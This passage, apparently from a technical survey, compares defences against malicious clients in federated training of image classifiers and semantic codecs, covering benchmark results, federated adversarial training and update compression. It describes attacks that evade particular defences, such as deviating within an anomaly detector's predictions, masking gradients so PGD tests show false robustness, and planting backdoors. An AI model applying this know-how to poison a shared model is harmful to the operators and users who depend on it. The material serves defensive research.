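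The penalty stops growing at the radius $\tau$, so updates beyond it have no influence. The server starts from a guess, moves it towards the updates within the radius, and repeats. The older Huber loss grows linearly beyond $\tau$, so distant updates still have limited influence. Wang and colleagues proved that minimising the Huber loss is equivalent to centred clipping, and that this influence biases the result when attackers send large updates.

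With a radius of 1, the Huber loss gives 1.25 in the five-client example and the new loss gives 1.0. The new loss is right if the fifth client is an attacker, but if that client is honest, the correct answer is 1.8 and the new loss is further off than the Huber loss. Ignoring distant updates therefore doesn't help the server recognise an unusual honest client.

A good choice of radius could help in principle. The theory sets the radius from the true average and variance of the honest clients. For these five clients, with an allowance of one attacker, that gives a radius just over 3.2. The fifth client is 3.2 from the average, so the rule would narrowly include it. But the server doesn't know the true values. Wang and colleagues estimate them from medians, which the fifth client hardly affects. When the rule starts from the median, the estimated radius is 0.2, and the fifth client is excluded.

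The guarantee assumes that $B=0$ and that the server doesn't underestimate the number of attackers. It gives the new rule and centred clipping the same coefficient,

$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}},$$

which is 1.0 for 10% attackers, slightly worse than the trimmed mean's 0.84. The case for the new rule therefore rests on experiments. With 6 attackers among 20 clients and half of the digits sorted by label, its lowest accuracy under six attacks was 93%, compared with 87% for the median, 75% for the trimmed mean and 10% for the Huber loss. It did best against large false updates. Under the mimic and A Little Is Enough attacks, whose updates resemble those of honest clients, the Huber loss was one or two points better.

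### Measuring heterogeneity in a semantic encoder

None of these papers reports $G$ or $B$ for a semantic encoder. Allouah and colleagues estimated them for logistic regression, a much simpler model, on handwritten digits. They computed all the honest gradients at 101 points on the line between a very distant starting point and the best weights found without attackers. For each of 100 values of $B$, they found the smallest $G$ that fitted, then kept the pair with the lowest error bound. Since the definition covers every possible setting of the weights, a search along one line can miss larger differences elsewhere.

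Researchers could do something similar for DeepJSCC with the photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches that Nguyen and colleagues used. They would save the model at intervals during training without attackers, compute each client's gradient at every saved point, and compare the variance with the squared average. Measurements along the path that training takes would describe a real system better than measurements along a straight line through weights that training never reaches. With 20 vehicles, a measured $B^2$ of 0.5 would put the theoretical limit at seven attackers, and a $B^2$ of 8 would put it at one.

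## How the defences compare in side-by-side tests

Until someone measures $G$ and $B$ for a semantic encoder, an operator has to choose a defence based on experiments. These are hard to compare because most papers test one new method against a few older ones under their own conditions. In their 2025 benchmark, *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions.

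The tests used a small network trained on the MNIST digits and a larger one, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. In half the runs, every client had the same mix of classes. In the other half, a random draw gave each client many examples of some classes and few of others. Clients either took a single gradient step before each upload or trained for several steps. The tests covered 2,040 settings in total.

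### Accuracy under poisoned updates

The table gives the average accuracy (in per cent) with uneven data, under attacks that alter the updates directly.

| Defence | MNIST, single step | CIFAR-10, single step | MNIST, several steps | CIFAR-10, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 47.0 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Krum | 45.5 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 56.1 | 48.8 | 64.3 |
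| Median | 52.3 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 71.0 |
| DnC | 66.1 | 52.3 | 74.5 | 75.4 |
| FLTrust | 88.3 | 69.3 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 26.4 | 24.2 | 29.5 | 44.7 |

FLTrust was far ahead on MNIST. In the single-step scheme there, eight of the 17 defences did worse than the plain mean, which is no defence. The main reason is probably that 24 of the 50 clients were malicious. At that share, 48%, the breakdown point rules out any guarantee unless $B^2$ is below about 0.08, so a server with no outside information could hardly have done well. FLTrust has such information, and the benchmark gave it root data with the same distribution as the clients' data, so its 88.3% is a best case.

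Krum's requirement, $2f+2<n$, also fails here, because both sides equal 50. Krum scores each update by its distances to its 24 nearest neighbours. If the attackers all send the same update, each of them has 23 neighbours at distance zero and only one honest neighbour to count, whereas an honest client's 24 nearest neighbours are all at some distance. Krum then picks the attackers' update unless it is about five times as far from the honest updates as the honest updates are from each other. In a separate test on MNIST, raising the number of attackers from 5 to 24 cut Krum's accuracy by about 35%, but FLTrust's and DnC's by about 1%.

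The trimmed mean's low score may come from its settings. Against 24 attackers among 50 clients, it should discard the 24 highest and 24 lowest values and average the remaining two, which gives the median. It scored 12.5 points below the median, so it probably discarded far fewer values in the benchmark.

Gaps of a point or two in average accuracy, such as the one between Krum and the plain mean on MNIST, are weak evidence that one rule is better. A single attack that cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% under one rule but fails under the other changes the gap between their averages over eight attacks by ten points.

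The defences' accuracies are closer together on CIFAR-10, where four of the 20 clients were malicious, than on MNIST, where 24 of 50 were. CIFAR-10 is also the harder dataset. The share of attackers strongly affects A Little Is Enough, an attack that shifts each weight by 1.43 standard deviations in the MNIST setup but by only 0.16 in the CIFAR-10 setup. With uneven data and single steps, the attack lowered the defences' average accuracy from 94% to 32% on MNIST and from 63% to 58% on CIFAR-10.

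Krum also did worse than the plain mean on CIFAR-10, although its requirement was met there. Uneven data are the likely cause, because with even data Krum scored 65.8% and the mean 57.4%. Krum's accuracy was also about the same (44.6%) under attacks that mostly plant backdoors and don't necessarily lower accuracy, so most of the loss probably comes from relying on a single client's update. *SpectralKrum* (2025) also attributes the failure of such rules to uneven data.

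Norm clipping scored 61.8% on MNIST and 63.5% on CIFAR-10 in the single-step scheme, better than the median on both. This is a good result for such a simple limit, and the attacker shares were far above those that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Norm clipping also takes little computation. In the benchmark's timing test, DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging, and Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long.

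### Bucketing outside its limits

Bucketing has the lowest score in every column of the table, although in theory it should help with uneven data, and it did help in Karimireddy and colleagues' own tests. The benchmark applied Krum to the bucket averages. Its bucket size is specified only in the published code, but even buckets of two are too large for these shares of attackers.

On MNIST, buckets of two give 25 averages, and a random shuffle puts at least one attacker into about 18 of them. Krum's formula would count 25 − 24 − 2 = −1 neighbours, which is meaningless. On CIFAR-10 there are ten averages, up to four of them corrupted, and Krum needs more than ten averages to tolerate four corrupted ones. The low scores are therefore a reason for caution when operators don't know how many attackers they face, but they are not evidence against bucketing when attackers are few.

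*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests bucketing more fairly at its lower attacker fractions. It uses 200 clients and pairs bucketing with Bulyan, the geometric median or centred clipping instead of Krum. When 10% or 20% of clients are attackers, buckets of two keep the corrupted averages in the minority. At 30%, about half the averages would be corrupted, and at 40%, nearly two thirds.

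### Several local steps per round

Most defences did better against poisoned updates when clients trained for several steps before each upload. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, Multi-Krum rose from 46.0% to 71.5% and Bulyan from 43.3% to 71.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra steps even out small deviations and make large ones easier to detect. Part of the gain comes from better training, because average accuracy without an attack also rose, from 63% to over 70%. Better training can't explain the results on MNIST, where accuracy without an attack fell slightly but DnC still gained eight points under attack.

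Another reason, according to Khan and colleagues, is that faster training leaves attackers fewer rounds. With the trimmed mean and 20% attackers on MNIST, training with one step per round took 2,000 rounds, and the attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With several steps per round, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack reduced this only to 96%. Each client's update is the same size in both cases, so taking several steps per round also used one fortieth of the bandwidth.

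### Backdoors

For backdoors, the benchmark also records the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The next table gives this rate with uneven data and single steps, averaged over seven attacks that corrupt the training data, most of them backdoors. Lower is better, and random guessing would score about 10%.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
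|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Norm clipping | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| Median | 39.3% | 54.0% |
| DnC | 59.6% | 26.4% |
| FLTrust | 20.4% | 45.9% |
| Krum | 39.0% | 9.4% |
| Bulyan | 22.1% | 13.8% |

Krum and Bulyan, which had poor accuracy on CIFAR-10, blocked nearly all the backdoors, probably because enlarged backdoor updates lie far from those sent by honest clients. But they also weaken the model. Under these attacks, Krum's accuracy was about ten points below that of the plain mean. FLTrust, whose clean root data lack the trigger, let many backdoors through on CIFAR-10. The choice of defence might therefore depend on whether an operator is more worried about a hidden trigger or a useless model.

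*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that several popular ones performed worse than earlier papers had reported. It recommends using a low learning rate on the server and selecting a small share of a large pool of clients each round. A roadside unit with ten cars can use a low learning rate, but it has too few clients to follow the second recommendation.

### Six faults in how researchers test defences

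Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six common faults in their experiments.

| Fault | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Data that are easy to protect | About 30% rely on MNIST alone |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% |
| Slow, single-step training | About 40% |
| Small groups of clients only | 76% |
| Simple attacks | About 40% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% |

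They then retested three defences to see how much the faults mattered. When 20% of participants were attackers, the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

The results also depended on how the data was made uneven. One common method sorts clients into groups that each favour one class, so clients within a group still resemble each other. A random draw of the kind used in the 2025 benchmark makes every client different. On Fashion-MNIST, at each method's most uneven setting, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with grouped clients and 86% with the random draw when there was no attack. The same attack reduced these figures to 75% and 59%, and a stronger attack reduced accuracy with the random draw to 51%.

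FLDetector, the second defence, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates don't match the prediction. It found every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, whose clients differ more. Khan and colleagues also designed an attack against it. A malicious client works out the server's prediction and deviates from it by about as much as honest clients usually do. With single-step training on MNIST and 20% attackers, FLDetector missed every attacker and removed 45% of the honest clients.

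The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after the server has found the attackers. The server stores all past updates, uses them to estimate what honest clients would have sent, and requests real updates only occasionally. On MNIST, FedRecover raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, a point below the original model. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, it remained 11% and 19% short of the original. In one comparison with equal numbers of uploads, training a new model with the honest clients reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached 76%. Training a new model also avoids storing past updates, which took about 200 gigabytes for MNIST.

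The 2025 benchmark avoids some of these faults because it includes strong attacks, uneven data and both training schemes. But it uses at most 50 clients, tests only one degree of unevenness and reports no results for individual clients. Newer work often has the same gaps. P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that most studies still use one uneven division of the data, usually a simple difference in the mix of classes. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends varying the unevenness, the share of attackers, how often attackers take part and how the server picks clients. It also recommends reporting results for each client.

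### A clustering defence from 2026

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, propose a defence that is meant to work even when attackers outnumber honest clients. (They are a different group from the one behind the benchmark.) The server has to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. In each round:

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and plots each update as a point on that plane.
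2. It sets a radius from the distances between the known honest clients, and groups points that have enough neighbours within it.
3. It keeps the group that contains the known honest clients, or the one nearest to them, along with any isolated points.
4. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the group, which can serve as bridges to isolated honest updates nearby.
5. The server groups the points again, drops the artificial ones and those still isolated, and averages the original updates of the rest.

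On CIFAR-10 without an attack, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the plain mean. Under the A Little Is Enough attack with 10% attackers, EnCAgg scored 81.0%, Krum 73.3%, FLTrust 56.5% and the mean 37.1%. With 60% attackers, EnCAgg scored 80.7%, while FLTrust fell to 20.2% and the other methods to about 17%.

The mean's collapse with 10% attackers is odd because that is only two of 20 clients. The standard formula for A Little Is Enough gives a shift of zero for those numbers, so the attack must have used a stronger setting. In the 2025 benchmark, an attack of the same name did little damage on CIFAR-10 with twice as many attackers. Scores from different papers are so hard to compare even when the dataset and attack appear to match.

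EnCAgg also did well against an attack designed to evade it. The malicious updates copied an honest client's position on the plane but differed from it in other directions. Accuracy was 97.5% when 10% of clients were attackers and 94.7% when 60% were. The attack can make only limited changes, because a large change shared by many attackers becomes one of the two directions of greatest variation and so appears on the plane.

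Because this attack is adaptive, the tests avoid the fault of weak attacks. They also include MIND, a collection of news-reading records, so they are not limited to easy images. The other four faults remain. There were only 20 to 50 clients, and the results combine all of them. Clients uploaded after every gradient step, which on CIFAR-10 meant 5,000 uploads of a network with about 11 million weights, or some 220 gigabytes per client.

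The most serious gap is that the description of the experiments doesn't mention unevenly divided data. EnCAgg relies on honest updates being closer to each other than to malicious ones, and the only client with sketches might be too far from the main group for the artificial points to reach. The known honest clients also matter, despite being few, because they set the radius. If an operator supplied two of its own cars as the known honest clients and both drove only by day, the radius might be too small to include cars that drive at night.

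### From classifiers to codecs

None of these tests involved training an encoder and decoder to reconstruct images or text. The largest failures should still occur in such models, because their causes don't depend on the task. If 24 of 50 clients send the same poisoned update, Krum's neighbour count favours those updates whether the weights belong to a classifier or a codec. Pan and colleagues' codec also failed under plain averaging when half the vehicles were malicious, and a defence that used trusted images prevented the failure.

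Smaller differences in classifier accuracy between rules are a poor guide to how the rules would affect a codec's image quality. A classifier's answer changes only when an error in its weights changes which class scores highest. If a robust rule lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.7 to 0.6, accuracy doesn't change. A similar error in a decoder changes the pixels of every image, so a rule that doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy could still make a codec's images blurrier.

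A classifier's error for each class can't exceed 1, but when a model is trained to reconstruct images with squared error, the gradient grows with the reconstruction error. A client with finely detailed photographs may therefore send much longer updates than one with plain cartoons. Clipping would then shorten the updates of the client whose images the model reconstructs worst, and Krum might never select them.

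In the benchmarks, clients differ mainly in which classes they hold and how many examples they have. Zhang and colleagues note in *SoK* that existing defences focus on these differences and neglect differences in the appearance and quality of the data. For a codec, appearance matters most, such as the difference between photographs and sketches. The benchmark results for uneven data therefore apply to a different problem from the one a semantic model would face.

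Two tests come a little closer to semantic communication. The MIND system uses an encoder to turn news articles into vectors and predicts which articles a user will read. On a scale where guessing scores 50, EnCAgg scored 65 without an attack and 63 to 64 with 60% attackers, when no other method got above 54. Toso and colleagues tested their shared encoder with local heads on predicting pupils' exam scores, using squared error as DeepJSCC does, and the local heads helped there too. But predicting one score is far easier than reconstructing 3,072 pixel values.

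A test on codecs would also have to report each kind of image separately. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and attacked a model that used the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of the ten classes' accuracies was only 27%, because the large class raised the overall figure despite the damage to the others. Similarly, the average SSIM for a test set of mostly photographs could look acceptable even if the sketches had become unreadable.

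## Adversarial training across many clients, some of them malicious

The benchmarks above measure ordinary accuracy and backdoors, but not resistance to crafted inputs. To protect a shared model against crafted inputs as well as poisoned updates, the clients have to do the adversarial training themselves, because they hold the data.

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) made the first known attempt at adversarial training across many clients, which they called federated adversarial training. In each round, every client uses PGD to generate adversarial samples from its own images against its own copy of the model. It then trains on a mixture of these and ordinary images, and the rest of the round goes as usual.

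### Why the clients drift apart

In any shared training, the clients' models diverge during a round because their data differ. Adversarial training adds another cause, because each adversarial sample depends on the model's current weaknesses as well as on the image. Suppose one car drives by day and another by night, and both start the round with the same weights. After a few passes over its data, the day car's model suits bright streets, and PGD finds perturbations that fool that model there. The night car's model has different weaknesses, so PGD generates different samples for it. Training on these samples moves the two models further apart, which makes the next samples even more specialised.

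In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021), Shah, Dube and colleagues checked this explanation with five clients that held different mixes of CIFAR-10 classes. They compared two of the clients' networks layer by layer, scoring from 0 to 1 how similarly they represented the same images. The scores were generally lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training, especially in layers near the output.

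In *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a simpler measure, the distance between a client's weights and the average weights. This distance grew as the local adversarial samples became stronger, so an operator who asks for stronger samples to gain robustness also gets clients whose weights differ more.

### The cost in accuracy

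Shah and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and one on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on adversarial samples. Ordinary training gave a robust accuracy of zero in every case.

| Network | Training and measure | One central dataset | Five clients, similar data | Five clients, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
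| NIN, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, clean | 88% | 87% | 78.5% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, clean | 75% | 74.5% | 67% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, robust | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, clean | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, clean | 75% | 75% | 68.5% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, robust | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| EMNIST network | Ordinary, clean | 87% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
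| EMNIST network | Adversarial, clean | 84.5% | 84% | 84% |
| EMNIST network | Adversarial, robust | 72% | 72% | 58% |

Spreading the training over clients with similar data barely reduced accuracy, but uneven data lowered robust accuracy by 6 to 14 points. The additional damage from uneven data under adversarial training is mostly to robustness. Uneven data lowered the first network's clean accuracy by 7.5 points with adversarial training and 8.5 without, and on EMNIST the adversarially trained network lost no clean accuracy. These figures don't support Shah and colleagues' claim that clean accuracy also drops much more under adversarial training.

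Adversarial training can lose more accuracy when there are more clients. Zizzo and colleagues simulated 3,500 clients, each with one person's handwriting, and three took part in each round. Training failed to converge when half or all of the samples were adversarial. It converged when clients used 10% adversarial samples for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the remaining 2,300. The final model had a clean accuracy of 72% and a robust accuracy of 34%, compared with 82% and 37% for central adversarial training. A more thorough PGD attack lowered the robust accuracy of all these models by another 10 to 20%, and Zizzo and colleagues had not worked out why. They also point out that an operator can't always search for good settings, such as the share of adversarial samples, because the data stay with the clients.

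*Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which 100 clients trained on CIFAR-10, ten per round. In one comparison, uneven data reduced the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 58% to 47% and its robust accuracy from 32% to 27%. In another, clean accuracy fell from 59% to 15%, where guessing would give 10%. The two comparisons probably divided the data differently. Either way, results from adversarial training on one central dataset poorly predict what a group of clients will achieve.

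### Keeping the clients together

Letting clients train for less time between uploads can limit drift, but it takes more rounds. With a single pass over the data per round, Shah and colleagues needed about 800 rounds for adversarial training, compared with 300 for ordinary training. More passes per round raised robust accuracy sooner, but it fell later in training. Their solution, FedDynAT, starts with many passes per round and gradually reduces the number. It also penalises each client for changing weights that are important to other clients' models.

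FedDynAT needed only 100 rounds to reach 66.8% clean and 35.9% robust accuracy, almost the same as the slow method. It saves less bandwidth than the round count suggests, because the penalty requires each client to upload a second number for every weight, so 100 rounds use as much upload as 200 ordinary ones. Plain averaging with the same falling schedule reached 66.8% and 35.0% in 100 rounds without the second number, so most of the benefit comes from the schedule. With ten clients, the penalty helped more, adding about two points of robust accuracy.

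Zhu and colleagues change the averaging instead. Each client reports its loss on its own adversarial samples, and the server gives more weight, for example 1.2 times as much, to the clients with the lowest losses. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, this raised clean accuracy from 58% to 63% and accuracy under PGD from 33% to 37%. On CIFAR-100, the gain was only about one point. Giving more weight to the clients with the highest losses made the model worse.

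This method is risky when some clients are malicious, because the server cannot check the losses that clients report. An attacker can gain influence by reporting a low loss. An honest client with difficult images loses influence, and it could easily be the only client with sketches.

Clients also drift less if they share some data. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, gave every client the same balanced set of images in addition to its own. They report that accuracy under PGD rose from 59% to 67% and clean accuracy to 85%. But clients with similar data had reached a clean accuracy of only 66%, so sharing is unlikely to explain the whole increase. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also reports that shared data raised both accuracies. A server with trusted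 images could give some to clients, but it should keep its test images private so that attackers can't prepare updates that do well on them.

Recent work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tested samples that an attacker had computed on a different model. Models from ordinary federated training had less than 1% accuracy on them. For one of the networks tested, with data spread unevenly across clients, a new method beat plain federated adversarial training by 3 points on clean images and by 8 to 9 points on these samples. However, a malicious client has the shared model, so it doesn't need to compute its samples on a different one.

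Zizzo and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that a shared model can become robust even if only some clients do adversarial training, so phones and other weak devices might be able to skip it.

### Robust rules during adversarial training

Zizzo and colleagues also tested what happens when some clients attack the training. They used 51 clients with similar data, including as many attackers as each aggregation rule is designed to withstand. The attackers used the method from A Little Is Enough, which makes small, steady shifts.

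| Rule | Attackers | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0 | 99.1% | 90.9% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 99.0% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 94.0% | 46.2% | 70.0% | 50.5% |
| Bulyan | 0 | 99.1% | 92.7% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Bulyan | 12 | 96.6% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 60.1% |

On MNIST, the attack on the trimmed mean lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and robust accuracy by 47. An operator who checked only ordinary images would miss the larger drop, so a server that tests updates on trusted data should also test them on adversarial versions of those data. The 46% robust accuracy was the best the trimmed mean achieved under attack, and it fell quickly afterwards.

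Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection, but the comparison favours Bulyan because it faced half as many attackers as the other defences and a smaller shift. It faced only 12 because it needs $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so an operator who expects 24 attackers among 51 clients could not use it.

### A model that only looks robust

Krum's failure was more deceptive. If Krum selects a malicious client's update, that client determines the next model. Zizzo and colleagues used this to install a model with masked gradients, which give PGD almost no useful gradient information. The model therefore appears robust when tested with PGD, but an attacker who knows about the masking can still fool it easily.

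On MNIST, the standard PGD test gave a robust accuracy of 82%, the same as for Krum without attackers. An attack that bypassed the masking reduced this to 0.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy appeared to be 67% but was really 4%. But clean accuracy on MNIST also fell from 97% to 88%, which might have alerted a careful operator. The trimmed mean and Bulyan resisted the malicious clients' attack because they combine values from several clients, which removes the precise changes the attack depends on.

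But those rules assume that attackers are a minority in every round. In their follow-up, *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, and selected five at random per round. A median of five tolerates two attackers. With 35% of clients malicious, about 23% of rounds include three or more. Even with 10% malicious, about nine rounds in 1,000 would. Once the model is nearly finished, a single round that the attackers control is enough to replace it.

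The proposed defence tests the combined model on data that the server holds. As well as attacking these images with PGD, the server certifies them, which means calculating what the model could output for every perturbation up to a given size. For example, suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.3 and each can change by up to 0.1. If the model's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the wrong one by $2x_1-x_2$, the lead is

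$$2(0.5+0.1e_1)-(0.3+0.1e_2)=0.7+0.2e_1-0.1e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ lie between −1 and 1. The lead is always between 0.4 and 1.0, so no perturbation of this size can change the answer. Masked gradients make no difference, since the calculation doesn't search for an attack. In a real network, the calculation has to approximate some layers and errs on the side of caution, so it often can't certify large perturbations even if the model withstands them. The server therefore also records a certified loss, which measures how far a wrong class could overtake the correct one in the worst case.

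The next table gives the results on MNIST for an honestly trained model and two that attackers tampered with. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all three models were supposed to withstand changes of 0.25.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, changes up to 0.25 | Certified accuracy, changes up to 0.1 | Certified loss, changes up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98.8% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 33 |
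| Masked gradients | 97.2% | 95.2% | 0% | 44,000 |
| Hidden backdoor | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0% | 202 |

Both tampered models looked more robust than the honest one on the standard test, but certification exposed them immediately. The server can then skip the round and keep the previous model.

An attacker who knows which images the server certifies can try to make the tampered model pass on those images alone. On MNIST this became harder as the number of images grew. With 500 images the attacker found no solution in 72 hours, and the server used 1,000. The more images the attacker matched, the more robust the model actually became, which defeats the purpose of the attack. On CIFAR-10 the attack didn't produce a working model.

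The defence accepts a model if each accuracy is at least 90% of the previous round's and the certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Attackers could stay within these limits and still degrade the model over several rounds. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers can't coordinate across rounds, which is optimistic if they control nearly a quarter of the rounds. Certification is also slow, taking up to a few seconds per image for more complex data, so the server certified only 100 CIFAR-10 images, and the networks were small.

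### Whether adversarial training makes poisoning easier

The error bound for robust aggregation rules grows as honest clients differ more. If adversarial training increases those differences, the same rule should become less accurate and attackers should be harder to detect.

In the earlier seven-client example, the honest clients sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with an average of 1.02. Suppose adversarial training doubles each client's distance from that average, so that the updates become 0.38, 0.78, 0.98, 1.18 and 1.78. If two attackers copy the lowest honest value, the median falls from 0.9 to 0.78, which is 24% below the honest average instead of 12%. Krum's result falls from 0.7 to 0.38, which is 63% below the average instead of 31%.

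This argument is an inference that the studies described here only partly confirm. All clients start a round with the same weights, so the distance that Zhu and colleagues measured is also the distance between a client's update and the average update. That distance grew with stronger adversarial samples, as the argument predicts. But stronger samples might also lengthen the average update, and a larger error would then do less harm. Zhu and colleagues' main experiments also used averaging methods, not robust rules.

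In Zizzo and colleagues' experiments without attackers, the trimmed mean and Bulyan lost hardly any robust accuracy, so the spread between honest clients can't have been a serious problem when their data were similar. Under attack, robust accuracy on MNIST fell far more than clean accuracy. A larger spread could explain this, but robustness might also be easier to destroy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same clients with and without adversarial samples, and in both cases measure the spread and run the same attack.

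In an experiment in *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), fifteen clients with uneven data adversarially trained a large pre-trained image classifier, and one of them flipped its labels. A three-dimensional plot of the clients' updates showed the malicious client among several honest ones that had drifted away from the main group. Dropping all the distant clients gave better average accuracy than keeping every client, but it also discarded what the honest ones among them had learned.

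Lorica is designed to avoid this loss by grouping clients with similar updates, then dropping updates unusually far from their group's median. Each client also keeps its own final classifier. For the medium-sized model, each client uploads about 1 million numbers instead of 85 million. When one or two of the 15 clients (5 to 15%) were malicious, Lorica did better than its predecessor, Sylva, combined with a median or a trimmed mean.

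Part of that lead doesn't come from the filter, because Lorica also beat Sylva when there were no malicious clients, by 57.5% to 55.0% under PGD on CIFAR-10. Lorica's convergence proof assumes that filtering doesn't bias the direction of the update, which is in doubt when honest and malicious clients overlap. The comparison with standard federated adversarial training is also hard to trust. That method scored 39% on clean images and 42.5% under PGD, but a strong attack shouldn't raise accuracy, since the attacker could always leave an image unchanged.

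A server with plenty of its own images might avoid the conflict by doing the adversarial training itself, where malicious clients can't interfere, after the clients have trained the model in the ordinary way under a robust aggregation rule. This would take far more than the hundred images that FLTrust needs, and the model would be most robust on the kinds of image the server has.

The federated experiments in this section all used classifiers, and none of the tests of semantic systems described earlier combined crafted inputs with poisoned client updates. A codec could make the conflict between clients worse. Adversarial training probably removes fine detail, which may do little harm to photographs but could erase the lines of a sketch. Honest clients with photographs and honest clients with sketches would then send conflicting decoder updates.

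## Saving bandwidth while staying robust

A robust aggregation rule adds no traffic, because the server computes a median or a Krum score from updates it already receives. But shared training already uses a lot of bandwidth, and engineers want to reduce it by compressing the updates or letting radio signals add up in the air. Both methods can weaken the robust rules or make them impossible to apply, so researchers disagree about how much bandwidth a robust system can save.

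### The bandwidth bill

Suppose a semantic model has 10 million weights, each a 32-bit number. One update then takes 40 megabytes, and 20 clients that train for 100 rounds upload 80 gigabytes. Shah and colleagues' adversarial training took 800 rounds instead of 300, which would increase the total upload for this model and these clients from 240 gigabytes to 640.

A client can use fewer bits for each number, or it can send only some of the numbers, which is called sparsification. If it sends $k$ of the $d$ numbers (the coordinates), its compression ratio is $\alpha=d/k$, so sending a tenth of them gives $\alpha=10$. The list of coordinates to send is called a mask.

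A client that chooses its own mask has to tell the server which coordinates it sent. Marking them with one bit per weight adds 1.25 megabytes. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having the server choose one random mask for all clients. Clients can generate the mask from a short shared seed, so the server doesn't have to send it.

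| What each client uploads | Per round | 20 clients, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, 32 bits each | 40 MB | 80 GB |
| All coordinates, 8 bits each | 10 MB | 20 GB |
| A tenth of the coordinates, own mask | 5.25 MB | 10.5 GB |
| A tenth of the coordinates, shared mask | 4 MB | 8 GB |
| Only the sign of each coordinate | 1.25 MB | 2.5 GB |

The two kinds of mask differ less than they seem to, since a server could also give each client its own seed. Seeds would not work for top-$k$ sparsification, in which a client sends its largest coordinates, because which coordinates are largest depends on the client's data.

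The totals leave out downloads, which add another 40 megabytes per client per round unless the server can broadcast one copy to everyone. They also hold only if compressed training still takes 100 rounds, which is often not the case.

### How compression gives attackers cover

With random sparsification, the server multiplies the values it receives by $\alpha$ and fills in zeros elsewhere. The result $\tilde g_i$ equals the true gradient $g_i$ on average, but it is noisy:

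$$\mathbb E[\tilde g_i]=g_i,\qquad \mathbb E\lVert\tilde g_i-g_i\rVert^2=(\alpha-1)\lVert g_i\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose 20 honest clients all have a gradient of 1 for some weight. Each sends a tenth of its coordinates, chosen with its own mask and multiplied by ten to make up for those it leaves out. For each client, the server records 10 with probability one tenth and 0 otherwise. The plain mean is still 1 on average, but the median is almost always 0, and a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end averages only 0.32. Both robust rules therefore lose most of the update, even though all the clients agree.

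Attackers can exploit this noise, which has a standard deviation of 3. In the earlier example, the A Little Is Enough attack shifted each weight by 0.29 standard deviations. Here the same shift would be 0.87, nearly as large as the gradient.

With a shared mask, the server records either 10 for all 20 clients or 0 for all of them. The median and the trimmed mean then equal the plain mean, and all three average 1 over many rounds. The noise remains, but it affects every client alike, so an attacker can't use it to hide a malicious update. However, real differences between clients grow. Gradients of 0.9 and 1.1 become 9 and 11 in the rounds when the mask includes that weight, and the variance between clients, averaged over rounds, is $\alpha$ times what it was.

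### Sign voting and error feedback

An early method, signSGD with majority vote, has each client send only the sign of each gradient coordinate. The server updates each weight using the majority sign. A client can't gain influence by sending a huge number, and the upload is 32 times smaller than with 32-bit gradients.

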